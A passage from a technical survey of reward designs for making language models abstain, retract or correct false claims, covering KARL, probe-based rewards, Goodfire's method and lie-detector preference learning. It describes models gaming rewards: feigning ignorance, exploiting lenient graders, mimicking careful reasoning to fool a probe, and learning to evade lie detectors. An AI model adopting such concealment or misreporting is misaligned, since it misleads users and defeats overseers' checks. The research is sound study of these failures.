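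The paper's own score gives a different ranking. It is the share of questions answered times the share not answered wrongly, plus the share abstained on times the share answered correctly. On this measure Qwen scores 51.3 with KARL and 26.0 with the fixed reward. But a model that abstains on everything scores zero, the same as one that gets everything wrong, so the score penalizes caution heavily.

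KARL still did better in seven of the eight comparisons when scored by right answers minus wrong ones, by margins of about 1 to 13 points. The comparisons covered both models on search questions, trivia, biomedical questions and multiple-choice science. The method seems to help, but the table does not show how much of the gain comes from estimating what the model knows.

### Why models stop answering

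Gao and colleagues designed their method to prevent a failure they had seen with the fixed three-way reward. When they trained Llama on 64 questions at a time, it soon answered "I don't know" to everything. Every answer then earned the same reward, so it stopped learning.

The collapse begins with groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, abstaining always scores above average, however small its reward. Early in training, they outnumbered groups with both abstentions and correct answers. The model evidently applied what it learned from them to questions it could have answered.

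Paying more for abstaining on unknown questions does not change this pressure. All the GRPO experiments in this comparison divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When a group contains only two different rewards, this division cancels the distance between them. Applying the published formulas to groups of eight gives these advantages for an abstention:

| Right, wrong, abstaining | Fixed three-way reward | KARL's rule |
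|---|---|---|
| 0, 7, 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| 1, 6, 1 | +0.90 | −0.38 |
| 3, 4, 1 | +0.13 | −0.77 |
| 6, 1, 1 | −0.90 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 8 | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards are equivalent in the first row, where the collapse starts, and differ only when the group contains a right answer. The fixed reward encourages abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, while KARL's rule discourages it if even one answer is right.

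KARL's rule alone gave 36.0% right answers, 50.0% abstentions and 14.0% wrong answers, close to the fixed reward's 34.9%, 53.6% and 11.5%. Most of the extra right answers on Natural Questions therefore came from splitting the training into two stages.

In the first stage, half the questions use a reward of +1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Wrong answers and abstentions then earn the same, so the model learns nothing from a group that contains only those, and training no longer favors abstaining over answering wrongly. The other half use KARL's rule, which keeps some abstentions in the samples. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's rule, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions. When Gao and colleagues used the first-stage mixture for the whole of training, the model answered 50.6% of questions correctly and 31.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 18.0%. The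 second stage thus removes errors but also loses some right answers.

The training mixture also matters. When the first stage rewarded only right answers on every question, the model stopped saying "I don't know" and never started again, finishing with 55.5% of its answers right and 44.5% wrong. As with Jha and colleagues' mathematics model, training had no sampled abstentions to reinforce. When the model was trained on easy questions, which it had got right about 90% of the time before training, it abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong, because it had seen too few questions on which abstaining was the better choice.

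### A contrary result

Wei and colleagues also tried adding an estimate of what the model knew to their rewards, with less success. These results are averages for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions, which it answered with the help of retrieved documents.

| Training reward | Right minus wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if right, otherwise −1 | 4.5 | 47.7% |
| The same, with a knowledge estimate | 11.7 | 38.3% |
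| +1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 25.6 | 18.8% |
| The same, with a knowledge estimate | 23.2 | 18.9% |

The estimate helped the two-way reward and slightly hurt the three-way one. Both versions with an estimate gave +1 for abstaining when the model didn't know the fact. When it did know, the three-way version gave 0 for abstaining and the two-way version gave −1. The version in the second row therefore has the same rewards as KARL, but it did much worse than the plain three-way reward.

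Wei and colleagues used the same models as KARL, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model does not explain why their results conflict. A more obvious difference is that they made their estimate once, before training, and they attribute their poor result to the estimate being out of date.

The number of samples may matter at least as much. They sampled 256 answers to each question and classed the fact as unknown only if every answer was wrong. A question that a model gets right on just 1% of attempts would pass as known about 92% of the time, compared with about 8% if they had drawn eight samples. When such a question passes as known, the two-way version gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions, so the model learns nothing from a group containing only those two. KARL's rule would usually encourage the abstention. Counting such questions as known could explain why the second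 row still has so many errors, even if the labels had stayed up to date.

Retrieval also changes what the estimate measures. Wei and colleagues supplied up to 50 web pages with each question in their main training set, so success depended partly on whether those pages contained the answer and whether the model found it. Gao and colleagues gave their models no documents. They also asked for direct answers of at most 64 tokens, whereas Wei and colleagues let the model reason first.

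The two sets of results are closer than they first appear. Measured by right answers minus wrong ones, KARL's rule without the first stage scores 22.0 on Natural Questions, slightly below the fixed three-way reward's 23.4. The two tie at 55.1 on trivia. The rule does better on biomedical questions, 44.4 to 35.0, and on multiple-choice science, 65.2 to 61.9. Neither paper reports giving the fixed reward the same first stage, which would show how much the knowledge estimate adds.

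Evidence also suggests that a fixed reward can teach a model to recognise what it doesn't know. On difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, Wei and colleagues' model abstained 84.5% of the time and gave wrong answers the other 15.5%. Models trained only for accuracy got nearly all of these questions wrong.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also uses a fixed reward. It gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only above two-thirds confidence. It adds a reward for reasoning whose factual claims agree with reference documents. On 300 difficult questions, this training reduced a DeepSeek model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model got about 1.7% right before and after training. When a model knows almost nothing, estimating its knowledge adds little,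 because refusing is nearly always better. But the reward was far from fully effective, since the trained model still attempted 59% of the questions.

### Mistakes by the grader

An estimate based on sampled answers also depends on recognising correct answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with fixed matching rules, the trained model answered no questions correctly, answered 3.6% incorrectly and abstained on the rest. Such rules can reject a correct answer because of its wording, making it appear that the model doesn't know the answer. This mistake would do more harm under KARL's rule, which would then reward the model for abstaining on a question it had just answered correctly.

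Gao and colleagues found that a language model can be too generous as a grader. When the grader alone sorted answers into right, wrong and abstaining, the model in training learned to write ambiguous answers, which the grader could count as right if they happened to include the correct fact and as abstentions otherwise. They now search for phrases such as "I don't know" first and send only the remaining answers to the grader. This closes one loophole, but it also counts a right answer as an abstention if it includes an unnecessary disclaimer.

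### Using more of the samples

KARL's rule makes no distinction between one right answer in eight and seven. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the proportion instead. If $n_c$ answers are right and $n_w$ are wrong, the estimated chance of success is

$$\hat p = \frac{n_c}{n_c+n_w}.$$

The calculation excludes abstentions. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, abstaining avoids an expected loss of $1-\hat p$ and gives up an expected gain of $\hat p$, so its net value is $1-2\hat p$. That value is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

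Putting this value straight into the reward is intended to encourage abstention, but it would also weaken the training signal from a rare right answer. Suppose a group contains one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. The estimated chance of success is 20%, so each abstention would earn 0.6 instead of 0. This raises the group's average reward and spreads out its rewards, so the right answer's advantage falls from 1.98 to 1.34. In Pan and colleagues' test, average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the fixed three-way reward, while a combined measure of how well the model chose when to abstain rose by only 0.15.

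They solve this by calculating the advantages with the fixed reward first, then adding $1-2\hat p$ to each abstention's advantage. In the example, the abstention's advantage rises from 0.54 to 1.14, and the right answer's stays at 1.98.

The arithmetic is persuasive, but the results are weak. The method made better choices about abstention than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, little more than half, and each result comes from a single training run. Halving the adjustment to 0.5 gave similar results on the six datasets reported in detail, but reducing it to 0.3 made most of them worse than with no adjustment. On one of these datasets, accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.5. This pattern looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the method.

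Huang and colleagues have better evidence that a sampled estimate can reduce errors. They trained models on school mathematics and rewarded right answers, accurate judgments of whether the model's own draft answer was reliable, and well-timed abstentions. A response of "I don't know" gained a point if all sixteen samples failed and lost one if any succeeded. Adding this abstention reward to ordinary training reduced wrong answers on one test from about 15.2% to 9.2%, while right answers barely fell, from 84.6% to 84.3%. The comparison was with training that did not reward abstention, so it doesn't show whether a fixed reward for abstaining would have done as well.

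Huang and colleagues then checked whether the trained model abstained on the questions it could not answer. They sampled 64 more answers to each question and counted an abstention as justified if none was right. By this test, 78% to 83% of the abstentions were justified, and the model abstained on 66% to 73% of the questions it could not solve. Some of the unjustified abstentions may have been on questions the model solved only once in 64 attempts, and so hardly knew how to answer. The model's drafts give a clearer test, and by that test it rarely discarded a right answer it had just found. Across the four sets of questions, 2,454 drafts reached the right answer, and in 33 of these cases the model then gave no usable final answer.

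### What silence earns

When training judges what a model knows by its output, the model can gain by appearing ignorant. None of these experiments tested for this, but it follows from KARL's published rule.

A model that attempts every question and is right 90% of the time earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points per question. If it says "I don't know" to everything, none of its samples is right, so every question counts as unknown and it earns 1 point each time. This matches the score of a model that answers correctly whenever it knows the fact and abstains otherwise, and beats any model that does less well. As with wilful blindness in law, a party can gain by keeping evidence of its knowledge hidden, although the model need not do so deliberately. Under the fixed three-way reward, a model that always abstains earns 0.

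GRPO does not push the model straight towards this maximum, because it compares each answer only with others to the same question. If all eight samples abstain, they all earn +1 and every advantage is zero. If one sample answers correctly, the question counts as solvable, so the seven abstentions earn −1 and the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65. If that sample answers incorrectly instead, its advantage is −2.65. A model that usually abstains therefore learns to answer a question if it would be right more than half the time, provided that it sometimes attempts the question.

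The threshold is lower for a model that nearly always answers. Suppose it has a chance $p$ of being right on each attempt, and one of its eight samples abstains. The abstention earns +1 only if the seven attempts all fail, so its expected reward is $2(1-p)^7 - 1$. An attempt has an expected reward of $2p - 1$. Abstaining is better when

$$(1-p)^7 > p,$$

which holds when $p$ is below about 20%. Between 20% and 50%, the rule tends to reinforce what the model already does, so two models with the same knowledge could end up with opposite habits. The fixed reward puts the threshold at 50% for both.

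This would explain why starting with a stage that encourages answering helps, and why KARL produced both more right answers and more wrong ones than the fixed reward. By the same reasoning, the lower threshold is about 32% with four samples and 13% with sixteen, so larger groups of samples should lead to fewer abstentions. The experimental results only partly match this prediction. Gao and colleagues' model abstained on 56.8% of questions with four samples and 40.6% with eight, but 42.2% with sixteen. Huang and colleagues' model abstained slightly more often as the groups grew.

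The experiment with KARL's rule alone is also reassuring. The model abstained on half the questions and still got 36.0% right, close to the untrained model's 38.7%. It did not learn to abstain on every question, which is consistent with comparisons within groups removing the direct incentive to do so.

That protection comes from the training algorithm, and a developer could easily lose it. An algorithm that compared rewards across questions would score a silent group as above average. A developer who chose between trained versions of a model by their average reward would favour the quietest one.

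Rewarding right answers more than abstentions would reduce the problem. Huang and colleagues give correctness a weight of 8 and abstention a weight of 4. If the correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a right answer gets 12 points from these two components and an abstention gets 4. Abstaining then has the higher average reward only if the model would be right less than a third of the time. Estimating the model's knowledge before training would also help, because the model could not lower that estimate by abstaining later. Wei and colleagues did this, though they blamed it for their poor result.

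### Models with a reason to misreport

In all these experiments, the models answered factual questions, mathematics problems or reasoning puzzles, and they gained nothing from a false answer unless the grader made a mistake. A wrong answer alongside several right ones was most likely a slip. The experiments therefore do not show how such rewards would affect a model that has learned to misreport because misreporting was rewarded.

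A shopping assistant that has learned to please customers might claim in all eight samples that an item has a feature, when the product data show that it doesn't. KARL's rule counts the question as unknown, although the answer is in the prompt. The eight false claims earn the same reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. If one sample instead says "I can't tell", it earns +1 and training encourages it. The assistant then learns to claim ignorance falsely, which is safer for the customer than the misreport but withholds a fact the assistant has. Training encourages the true answer only if at least one sample gives it.

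The sampled estimate therefore works best on occasional misreports and fails on consistent ones. A developer could instead judge the assistant's knowledge from neutral questions, as MASK does, but the assistant may then learn to answer those incorrectly too.

If the estimate were reliable, a designer might want to penalize a wrong answer more when the model could have given the right one, which none of these methods does. In a group of six right answers and two wrong ones, the larger penalty would have no effect under the original version of GRPO. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 point or 10, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

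If the group also contains an abstention, the heavier penalty does have an effect, but partly the wrong one. Suppose the group has six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention worth 0. With a penalty of 1, the abstention has an advantage of −0.90. With a penalty of 10, the wrong answer lowers the group's average below zero, and the abstention's advantage becomes +0.14. The penalty for misreporting would then encourage the model to claim ignorance on a question it nearly always gets right. Penalizing the abstention by 1 point, as KARL does, would lower its advantage only to −0.10.

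Pan and colleagues' technique suggests a way around both problems. A developer could calculate the advantages with ordinary rewards, then subtract an extra amount only from the wrong answer's advantage, leaving the abstention's at −0.90. The size of a misreport penalty would then matter, and the penalty would not raise the advantage of "I don't know".

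## Using a probe to decide which statements to penalise

Sampling eight answers gives a rough idea of whether a model can answer a short question. A long answer is harder to judge because the model may know some of its claims, guess others and misreport a few. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had the open model Gemma 3 12B write long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. An average answer contained 65 checkable claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, found support for 42, rejected 15 and could not settle the other 8.

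### One score for many claims

Suppose a grader scores each answer by the share of its claims that are true. GRPO then applies the answer's advantage to every token in it. If an answer with 42 true claims and 15 false ones scores below average, training makes all of them less probable. If another answer with 10 false claims scores above average, training reinforces all 10. These are errors of *credit assignment*, which means working out which part of an action earned the reward. They partly cancel over many answers, because false claims turn up more often in low-scoring answers, but a single score gives very little information about any one of 65 claims.

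The remedy is to score each claim separately. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) did this without a probe in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. Their method splits an answer into small factual statements, has the model being trained judge each one against outside sources, and turns the judgements into rewards for individual tokens. The model must therefore check every claim in every sampled answer, whereas a probe can score a claim from activations alone, with much less compute.

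Using internal signals does not solve credit assignment unless the developer also scores the claims separately. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained three versions of a model to work together: one rewrites the question, one picks the evidence and one writes the answer. A small classifier reads the strength of selected signals inside the network and estimates the risk $H$, between 0 and 1, that the answer is false. All three versions receive the same reward,

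$$R = \alpha F - \lambda H,$$

where $F$ measures the overlap with a reference answer, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the weight of each part. Compared with the strongest rival system, the share of answers containing an unsupported claim was 10.7, 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points lower on the three base models tested. But if an answer gives the right completion date for the Eiffel Tower and adds an unsupported number of rivets, the penalty falls on the date as well as the rivets. A system can also lower this error rate simply by saying less.

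### Where a probe can enter training

A developer can use a probe to filter the data before training starts. An and colleagues did this by keeping only the questions farthest from their probe's dividing line. The probe does not score the model's own answers during training, so training does not push the model to raise that score. A probe can also help a labeller by flagging doubtful statements in the answers being compared. The score then affects training only through the labeller's choices.

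A more direct method is to put the probe's score into the reward. The developer must then choose which network's activations the probe reads. One option is a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the text the trained model writes. Training does not change the copy, so the trained model can raise its score only by writing different text. The other option is the trained model itself. Its activations are better evidence of what it knew while answering, but training can then raise the score by changing those activations without changing the false statement.

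It also matters whether training uses gradients that run through the probe. A *gradient* measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the result. If it runs through the probe, it shows how to change the activations to get a better score, but if the probe only supplies a reward, training has to find such changes by trial and error.

When a penalty targets misreports, a frozen copy cannot show whether the trained model detected that its claim was false. A copy of the shopping assistant from before its training for user satisfaction could detect that a claim contradicts the product data in the prompt, even if the trained assistant had not. The copy is still a reasonable guide to facts learned in pretraining, since the two models share them.

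### From a flagged claim to a reward

Prasad and colleagues work at Goodfire, which builds tools for examining the internals of AI models. Their method uses four probes, which they trained on Gemma's activations with labels from Gemini. The first finds the claims in an answer by predicting whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. The second estimates the chance that a claim is false and flags it if the estimate is at least 70%.

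On held-out answers in which Gemini had marked the claims, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94. It was less accurate in use, where it depended on the first probe to find the claims and read the activations of the trained model. There, 88% of its flags were right, and it caught 61% of the false claims. These figures fell to 85% and 56% when the system inserted corrections into the answer as the model wrote it.

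Gemma then gets the flagged claim in a separate conversation, which presents the answer as a student's work. Gemma can maintain the claim, retract it or correct it. In one example, the trained model corrected a claim that the baseball player Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times, changing the number to seven. The third probe estimates the chance that a correction has fixed the error, and the fourth estimates the chance that a retraction has withdrawn the right claim. During training, both probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, and their estimates become the reward. The frozen Gemma also checks the wording, and replies that are unreadable or too vague get no reward or a small penalty.

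Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the reward for a retraction is multiplied by 0.65. If the probes give an attempted correction an expected score of $p$ and a retraction an expected score of $q$, correcting pays better when

$$p > 0.65q.$$

With $q = 0.9$, the model should attempt a correction if it expects a score above about 0.59. This works like the penalty for abstaining on a short question. A further penalty on retractions, adjusted during training, keeps the mix close to 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

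The published rules give a positive reward only for corrections and retractions, so the model gets no reward for maintaining a claim, even if the claim was flagged by mistake. Before training, Gemma maintained 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged. After training, it maintained at most about 0.1% of such claims. The trained model therefore withdrew or replaced a true claim about once per answer. A designer could avoid this by including true claims in training and rewarding the model for maintaining them.

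### The cost of the labels

Scoring with the probes over the first 300 training steps took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors, which cost $3,818 at $2.40 per processor per hour. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini for the same work would have cost $344,064, at 32,768 replies per step and $35 per thousand web searches. That is about 90 times as much, counting only the search fees.

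The comparison also leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice each, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price, and assuming one search per request, that comes to roughly $58,000. With this included, the probes still cost less than a fifth as much as Gemini for a single training run, and the cost per run falls if the developer can reuse them.

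Gemma can also grade its own replies in words, without a probe, but it did this badly. When the original Gemma wrote 256 replies to each flagged claim, using the probes to choose among them dealt successfully with 34% of the real errors, compared with 22% using Gemma's written scores. In an earlier version of the project, training on those written scores made the model produce more false claims.

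### What the 58% reduction consists of

The headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims, but most of it depends on the system that checks and corrects the answers. Averaging the paper's three training runs gives these counts, with the system choosing the best of 32 replies to each flagged claim:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
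| Trained model answering alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting errors repaired and true claims spoiled | 7.4 | 13 points |

Someone who used the trained model without the probes would get only the first 10 points. The largest contribution comes from inserting corrections in the text, which makes the model produce fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. This is partly because the model makes fewer claims overall, with an average of 59.1 per answer when corrections were inserted, compared with 63.4 when the trained model wrote alone. If the missing claims would have been false at the usual rate, they account for about 6 of the 35 points.

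Much of the benefit does not require reinforcement learning. The original Gemma, with the same probes and inserted corrections, already made 31% fewer false claims, so reinforcement learning added about 27 points. In a shorter article, also titled *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire attributes 24.9 of those 31 points to the effect of corrections on later text. Supervised fine-tuning on the examples used to train the reward probes reduced false claims by 39% overall but did not reduce them in the model's unaided answers, though Prasad and colleagues evaluated only one such run.

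The trained model's unaided answers contained almost exactly as many factual claims as the original model's, 63.4 against 63.6, so it did not gain its 10 points by avoiding them. Its scores on nine of ten standard tests of ability changed by at most one point, and its score on the tenth, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time.

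The inserted corrections sometimes ruined an answer. Asked about the US court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the trained model first corrected a mistake about what the government had seized. It later said that it was not familiar with any such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said. Similar failures occurred in about 3% of answers. A reward for retraction can therefore also produce false claims of ignorance.

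### Factual support and knowledge

Gemini's labels record whether a claim was true and whether a reply dealt with the error, but not what Gemma knew, so the probes do not separate misreports from ignorance errors.

The corrections offer some evidence about which errors were misreports and which came from ignorance. On the first attempt, the original Gemma fixed about 4% of the false claims that the probe caught, and the trained model fixed about 17%. The reward never contained the right answers, so Gemma presumably already knew most of the facts it corrected, which makes those errors misreports under the rewording test. Retractions suggest ignorance, but less strongly, because a model may retract a claim that it could have corrected.

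The method also never penalises the original false claim. It rewards what the model says after the probe has flagged that claim, so the 10-point improvement in unaided answers is a side effect of learning to make corrections. A penalty for misreports would have to apply to the tokens of the claim itself.

To set such a penalty, a developer would need labels for knowledge as well as truth. For each false claim, the developer could ask the frozen copy a neutral question, such as how many times Babe Ruth won the World Series, several times and in several wordings. Training does not update the copy, so the penalty does not affect its answers. If the copy usually answers correctly, the original claim is labelled a "misreport", and if it never does, an "ignorance error". The developer could then train a new probe to tell the two groups apart.

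Let $f$ be the estimated chance that a claim is false, $m$ the estimated chance that the model knew the truth if it is, and $L_i$ and $L_m$ the penalties for ignorance errors and misreports. The expected penalty is

$$f\,[L_i + m(L_m - L_i)].$$

With $L_i = 1$ and $L_m = 3$, a claim that is 90% likely to be false receives a penalty of 2.34 points if the model probably knew the truth ($m = 0.8$) and 1.08 points if it probably did not ($m = 0.1$). The developer could subtract this penalty from the advantage of only the tokens in that claim.

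Errors from the two probes would add up. In the trained model's unaided answers, the existing probe catches about 9.6 false claims per answer and wrongly flags 1.3 true ones. Suppose a fifth of these false claims are misreports, and the new probe detects 90% of them but wrongly labels 10% of the other flagged claims as misreports. It would then pick out about 1.7 misreports, 0.8 ignorance errors and 0.1 true claims per answer, so about a third of the heaviest penalties would be undeserved.

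### Penalising flattery

An earlier experiment came closer to penalising misreports. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to detect it in the activations of an RLHF reward model. They subtracted the probe's score $S$ from the ordinary reward $R$:

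$$\hat R = R - \lambda S.$$

They chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward among answers to the same question. The probe was trained on about 400 examples and classified 94% of held-out test examples correctly.

Papadatos and Freedman took knowledge into account in one of their four sets of examples. In it, a user misjudges whether a film review is positive or negative, and the assistant either agrees or gives the right answer. They kept only reviews that a related model had classified correctly when the user gave no opinion. Agreement with the user was therefore likely to be a misreport, because the model probably knew the right answer.

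They tested the penalty on comments about poems, where there may be no fact to misreport. They compared how often a model's comment became more positive when the user said they liked the poem and when the user said they disliked it. For one model trained with RLHF, Starling-LM, the figures were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points. In the main experiment, another model wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and the reward model picked the best. As the number of comments to choose from increased, the gap grew with the ordinary reward but shrank with the penalty.

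Picking the best of 32 comments puts much less pressure on a probe than reinforcement learning does. The model writing the comments never changes, so it cannot learn a style that the probe misclassifies as honest. Under reinforcement learning, even an accurate probe may fail, because the model has many training steps to find such a style.

### A near-perfect probe that made the model worse

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) produced this failure in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford. They used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. After ordinary training with a program that can check every answer, a linear probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the model would succeed.

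They then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 in 100 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. When they started from a model that had learned only by imitation, the score again reached 0.99 and correct answers fell from 30% to 17%.

The trained models had learned to sound like someone solving the puzzle. In the second run, for example, the model was asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, and wrote (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven features of careful-sounding reasoning, such as "step by step" and claims to have verified the result. After ordinary training, 15% of the model's attempts contained at least three of these features, and attempts with more features were more often correct. After training on the probe in the second run, every attempt contained at least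 three, and the number of features no longer predicted whether an attempt was correct.

As in Goodfire's method, the score came from a separate copy of the model, with no gradient passing back through the probe. But Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the copy with the latest version of the trained model in each round, whereas Goodfire kept the original. More importantly, the Stanford probe read the activations at the end of the model's reasoning, before the model wrote its answer, so the reward could not depend on whether that answer was right. Goodfire's reward probes read the finished correction or retraction, and were trained on more than 600,000 graded examples. Goodfire's method also included checks on wording and a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model.

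The collapse therefore shows that a high AUROC on a model's ordinary answers is not enough to establish that a probe is a safe reward, though it doesn't show that every probe reward will fail. Training pushes the model towards answers that score well, and these may be unlike any that the developer used to test the probe.

The same probe was useful when it did not replace the checking program. Using it to choose among 16 finished attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Yeung and Ramaswamy also trained a model on the product of the probe's score and the program's score. The program gives a wrong answer at most 0.1, so the product can't exceed 0.1 however high the probe's score is. This prevented the collapse, and 61.1% of first answers were correct, compared with 58.3% after ordinary training, though the difference was not statistically significant. In another version, the probe chose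 which four of eight attempts the model would learn from, while the program still supplied the reward. Accuracy barely changed, but the model gave about half as many answers per attempt.

A designer could limit a misreport probe in the same way. A checking program would decide whether an answer was false, and the probe would affect only the size of the penalty. With $L_i = 1$ and $L_m = 3$, every false answer would lose between 1 and 3 points. The model could still gain up to 2 points by making a misreport look like ignorance to the probe, but a false answer would always score worse than abstaining, which scores 0.

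### The dispute over training with internals

Goodfire's plans drew criticism in early 2026. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire argues that developers now train models by guess and check, and that examining what a model is learning would let them steer its training. It accepts that sending a gradient through a probe usually teaches the model to fool the probe. It therefore advises developers to avoid "fighting backprop", meaning trying to block something the data strongly push the model to learn. In its experiments with probe rewards, Goodfire found that changing a model's behaviour was much easier than changing its representations.

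Satya Benson (2026), in *goodfire and training on interpretability*, restates the main objection that training against any method of examining a model eventually makes the method less reliable. A developer who penalises bad thoughts may get a model that has the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. Critics call such training "the most forbidden technique". Benson grants that some of Goodfire's methods differ in choosing which parts of a training update to apply, but is unsure whether this is enough to avoid the problem.

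Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defends research on the subject in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training optimises for some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow measures of behaviour but forbid measures of internals. Some goals, such as having a model do something for the right reason, may also be easier to specify using its internals. He does not know whether leading models should be trained this way, and wants experiments to settle it.

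A commenter on Nanda's essay argues that developers who train only on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and activations for problems that the training has hidden. If they train on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the problem may have gone or may only have become harder to detect. The commenter also expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides problems, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that breaking one kind of probe doesn't necessarily break others, and that nobody yet has a lie detector he would trust for auditing.

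Another commenter observes that an ordinary reward model is much like a probe on a network's last layer, and developers have trained against reward models for years. This makes a total ban hard to justify. But a reward model is usually a separate network, so it is more like a probe on a frozen copy than a probe on the model being trained.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with the critics about straightforward uses of such training in language models but still supports the research. It gives the example of people feeling pleasure just from believing that a distant friend is happy. If the brain's reward system can respond to beliefs in this way, it already trains on something internal.

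The available measurements favour Goodfire's narrower claim, that a probe can keep working after it is used in training. Goodfire's probe for false claims caught 62% of them in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. Goodfire used that probe to choose which claims to work on, but not to set the reward. Training did optimise against the two reward probes, and they picked equally good corrections and retractions whether they read the original model or the trained one. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite a 2026 study in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable when its score was used in training, as long as no gradient ran through the probe.

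Much less is known about false claims that a model makes for gain. Goodfire's model had no incentive to defend its false claims once the probe had flagged them, whereas a shopping assistant that earns approval with false claims has one. Nanda suspects that training on internals to make a model safer harms later audits more than using them to teach, say, a better coding style. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so than about keeping it frozen, because retraining could teach the model to become unreadable to probes in general. If the probe stays frozen, the developer can probably train a new one afterwards.

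Goodfire proposes training with one set of methods and testing with another. For a misreport penalty, the developer could reward the model using a probe on the frozen copy, then audit the trained model with neutral questions and with new probes fitted to it. This works only if the methods fail independently. A model that had learned to feign ignorance when asked neutral questions could pass the first audit, and it could also pass the second if its activations had changed to match.

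## When lie detectors in training produce honesty and when concealment

A lie detector can influence training by helping people compare answers, even if it doesn't supply the reward. A hurried or inexpert reviewer will sometimes prefer a plausible falsehood to the truth, so the detector could send suspicious answers to an expert, who would mark down any misreport. The cheaper reviewer's verdict would stand for the rest.

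This arrangement penalises only the misreports that the detector catches. If the cheap reviewer prefers a misreport to the truth, a misreport that escapes the detector receives a higher reward than an honest answer. The model may become honest, or it may learn *concealment*, which means continuing to misreport in a way that training no longer detects.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set up an experiment that could produce either honesty or concealment. They had language models write about 65,000 conversations, each with some facts for an assistant, a user's question, a true response and a false one. In one example, the assistant works for an app company whose log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One response reports the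 incident and the other denies it. Every false response is a misreport because it contradicts something in the prompt.

They trained a linear probe on 5% of the conversations, using the correct labels. For the rest, they simulated the reviewers by giving each response a value.

| Response | Value |
|---|---|
| Misreport that the detector misses | +2 |
| True response | +1 |
| Misreport that the detector flags | −1 |

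If the true response has value $R_t$ and the misreport has value $R_d$, the reviewers prefer the truth with probability

$$\frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t}+e^{R_d}}.$$

They therefore prefer a missed misreport to the truth 73% of the time and a flagged one 12% of the time. (The paper's text gives 5% for flagged misreports, which does not match its formula.) A reward model learned from these choices and then scored the trained model's answers. The detector had no other role in training.

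### Results by detection rate and training method

Setting the detector's cutoff to catch more misreports also makes it wrongly flag more true responses. It wrongly flagged 1% of true responses when set to catch about 91% of misreports, and over 10% when set to catch more than 99%.

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO at a range of detector cutoffs. The trained model misreported on 8% of 100 test prompts when the detector caught 95% of misreports, and on 93% when it caught 57%. The change was abrupt, with misreports making up more than 85% of responses below a detection rate of about 70–75%, although an appendix gives a turning point nearer 60%. GPT-4o judged which responses were misreports and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

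The results were different with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which skips the reward model and makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other. At realistic detection rates, DPO models misreported less than 25% of the time, and they misreported gradually more often as detection got worse. With a detector that caught 82% of misreports, the model misreported on 15% of prompts, which is lower than the share of training pairs in which the simulated reviewers prefer the misreport (about 23%).

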